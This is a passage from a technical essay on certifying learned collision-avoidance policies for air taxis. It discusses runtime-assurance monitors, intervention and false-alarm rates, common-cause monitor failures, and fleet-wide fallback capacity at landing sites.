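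Suppose one intervention in 100,000 ends in a collision. A policy that needs an intervention every 10 flight hours would then cause 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, while one that needs an intervention every 1,000 hours would cause 10⁻⁸. This is a reason to keep interventions rare, as Aloor and colleagues aim to do with their corridor policy.

Under this reply, the applicant still needs evidence that the policy keeps interventions rare, but that evidence is much easier to collect. At one intervention every 1,000 hours, the invented fleet would have 200 a year, enough to check the rate within months, whereas nobody could check a collision rate of 10⁻⁸ that way. The applicant would still need separate evidence for the rate of failed interventions, measured on the conflicts that this policy leaves behind.

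The dilemma is therefore most serious in dense traffic. Where an air taxi seldom has more than one neighbour in range, a good monitor could provide most of the safety case. In crowded airspace, the applicant would need to limit traffic or assure the policy itself. In either case, ASTM F3269 advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The 2017 edition treated repeated use of the fallback in one flight as a possible sign that the function was performing badly.

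### Needless and simultaneous fallbacks

A monitor that checks the policy every second would make 720 million checks a year across the hypothetical fleet. If one in a million produced a false alarm, the fleet would have 720 needless interventions a year, about two a day. Each could send a taxi into another aircraft's path. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the policy and the fallback. One way to prevent rapid switching is to return control to the policy only after the taxi has regained some extra margin. This takes longer, but NASA's pilots had their worst losses of separation when they turned back too early.

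False alarms are more dangerous when they happen together. If interference disrupts satellite navigation over one district, every monitor there may reject the policy at the same moment. A flaw in the monitor could have the same effect, because all 60 taxis use the same design. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation for mission-critical systems, reports that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems. The established defence is to use different designs. Splitting the fleet between two monitor designs would limit the effect of a shared flaw, but the applicant would have to develop both to level A and test how taxis with different monitors behave together.

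A fallback that works for one taxi may fail for many, because it relies on free airspace. Choi and colleagues estimate that each landing site handles two take-offs or landings a minute at peak times. If the invented city had four sites and all departures stopped, the sites could accept eight taxis a minute, and the last of 34 would wait more than four minutes. A taxi circling at 57 metres per second needs a circle about 1.1 kilometres across at Choi and colleagues' maximum turn rate, and hovering would use much more energy.

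The operator could assign each taxi a holding height and a landing site before departure, and limit the number of taxis in the air to the number those sites can accept. The applicant should then simulate all the taxis switching to the fallback at once, starting at the busiest minute of the day with one landing site closed, and base the battery reserve on the longest wait to land.
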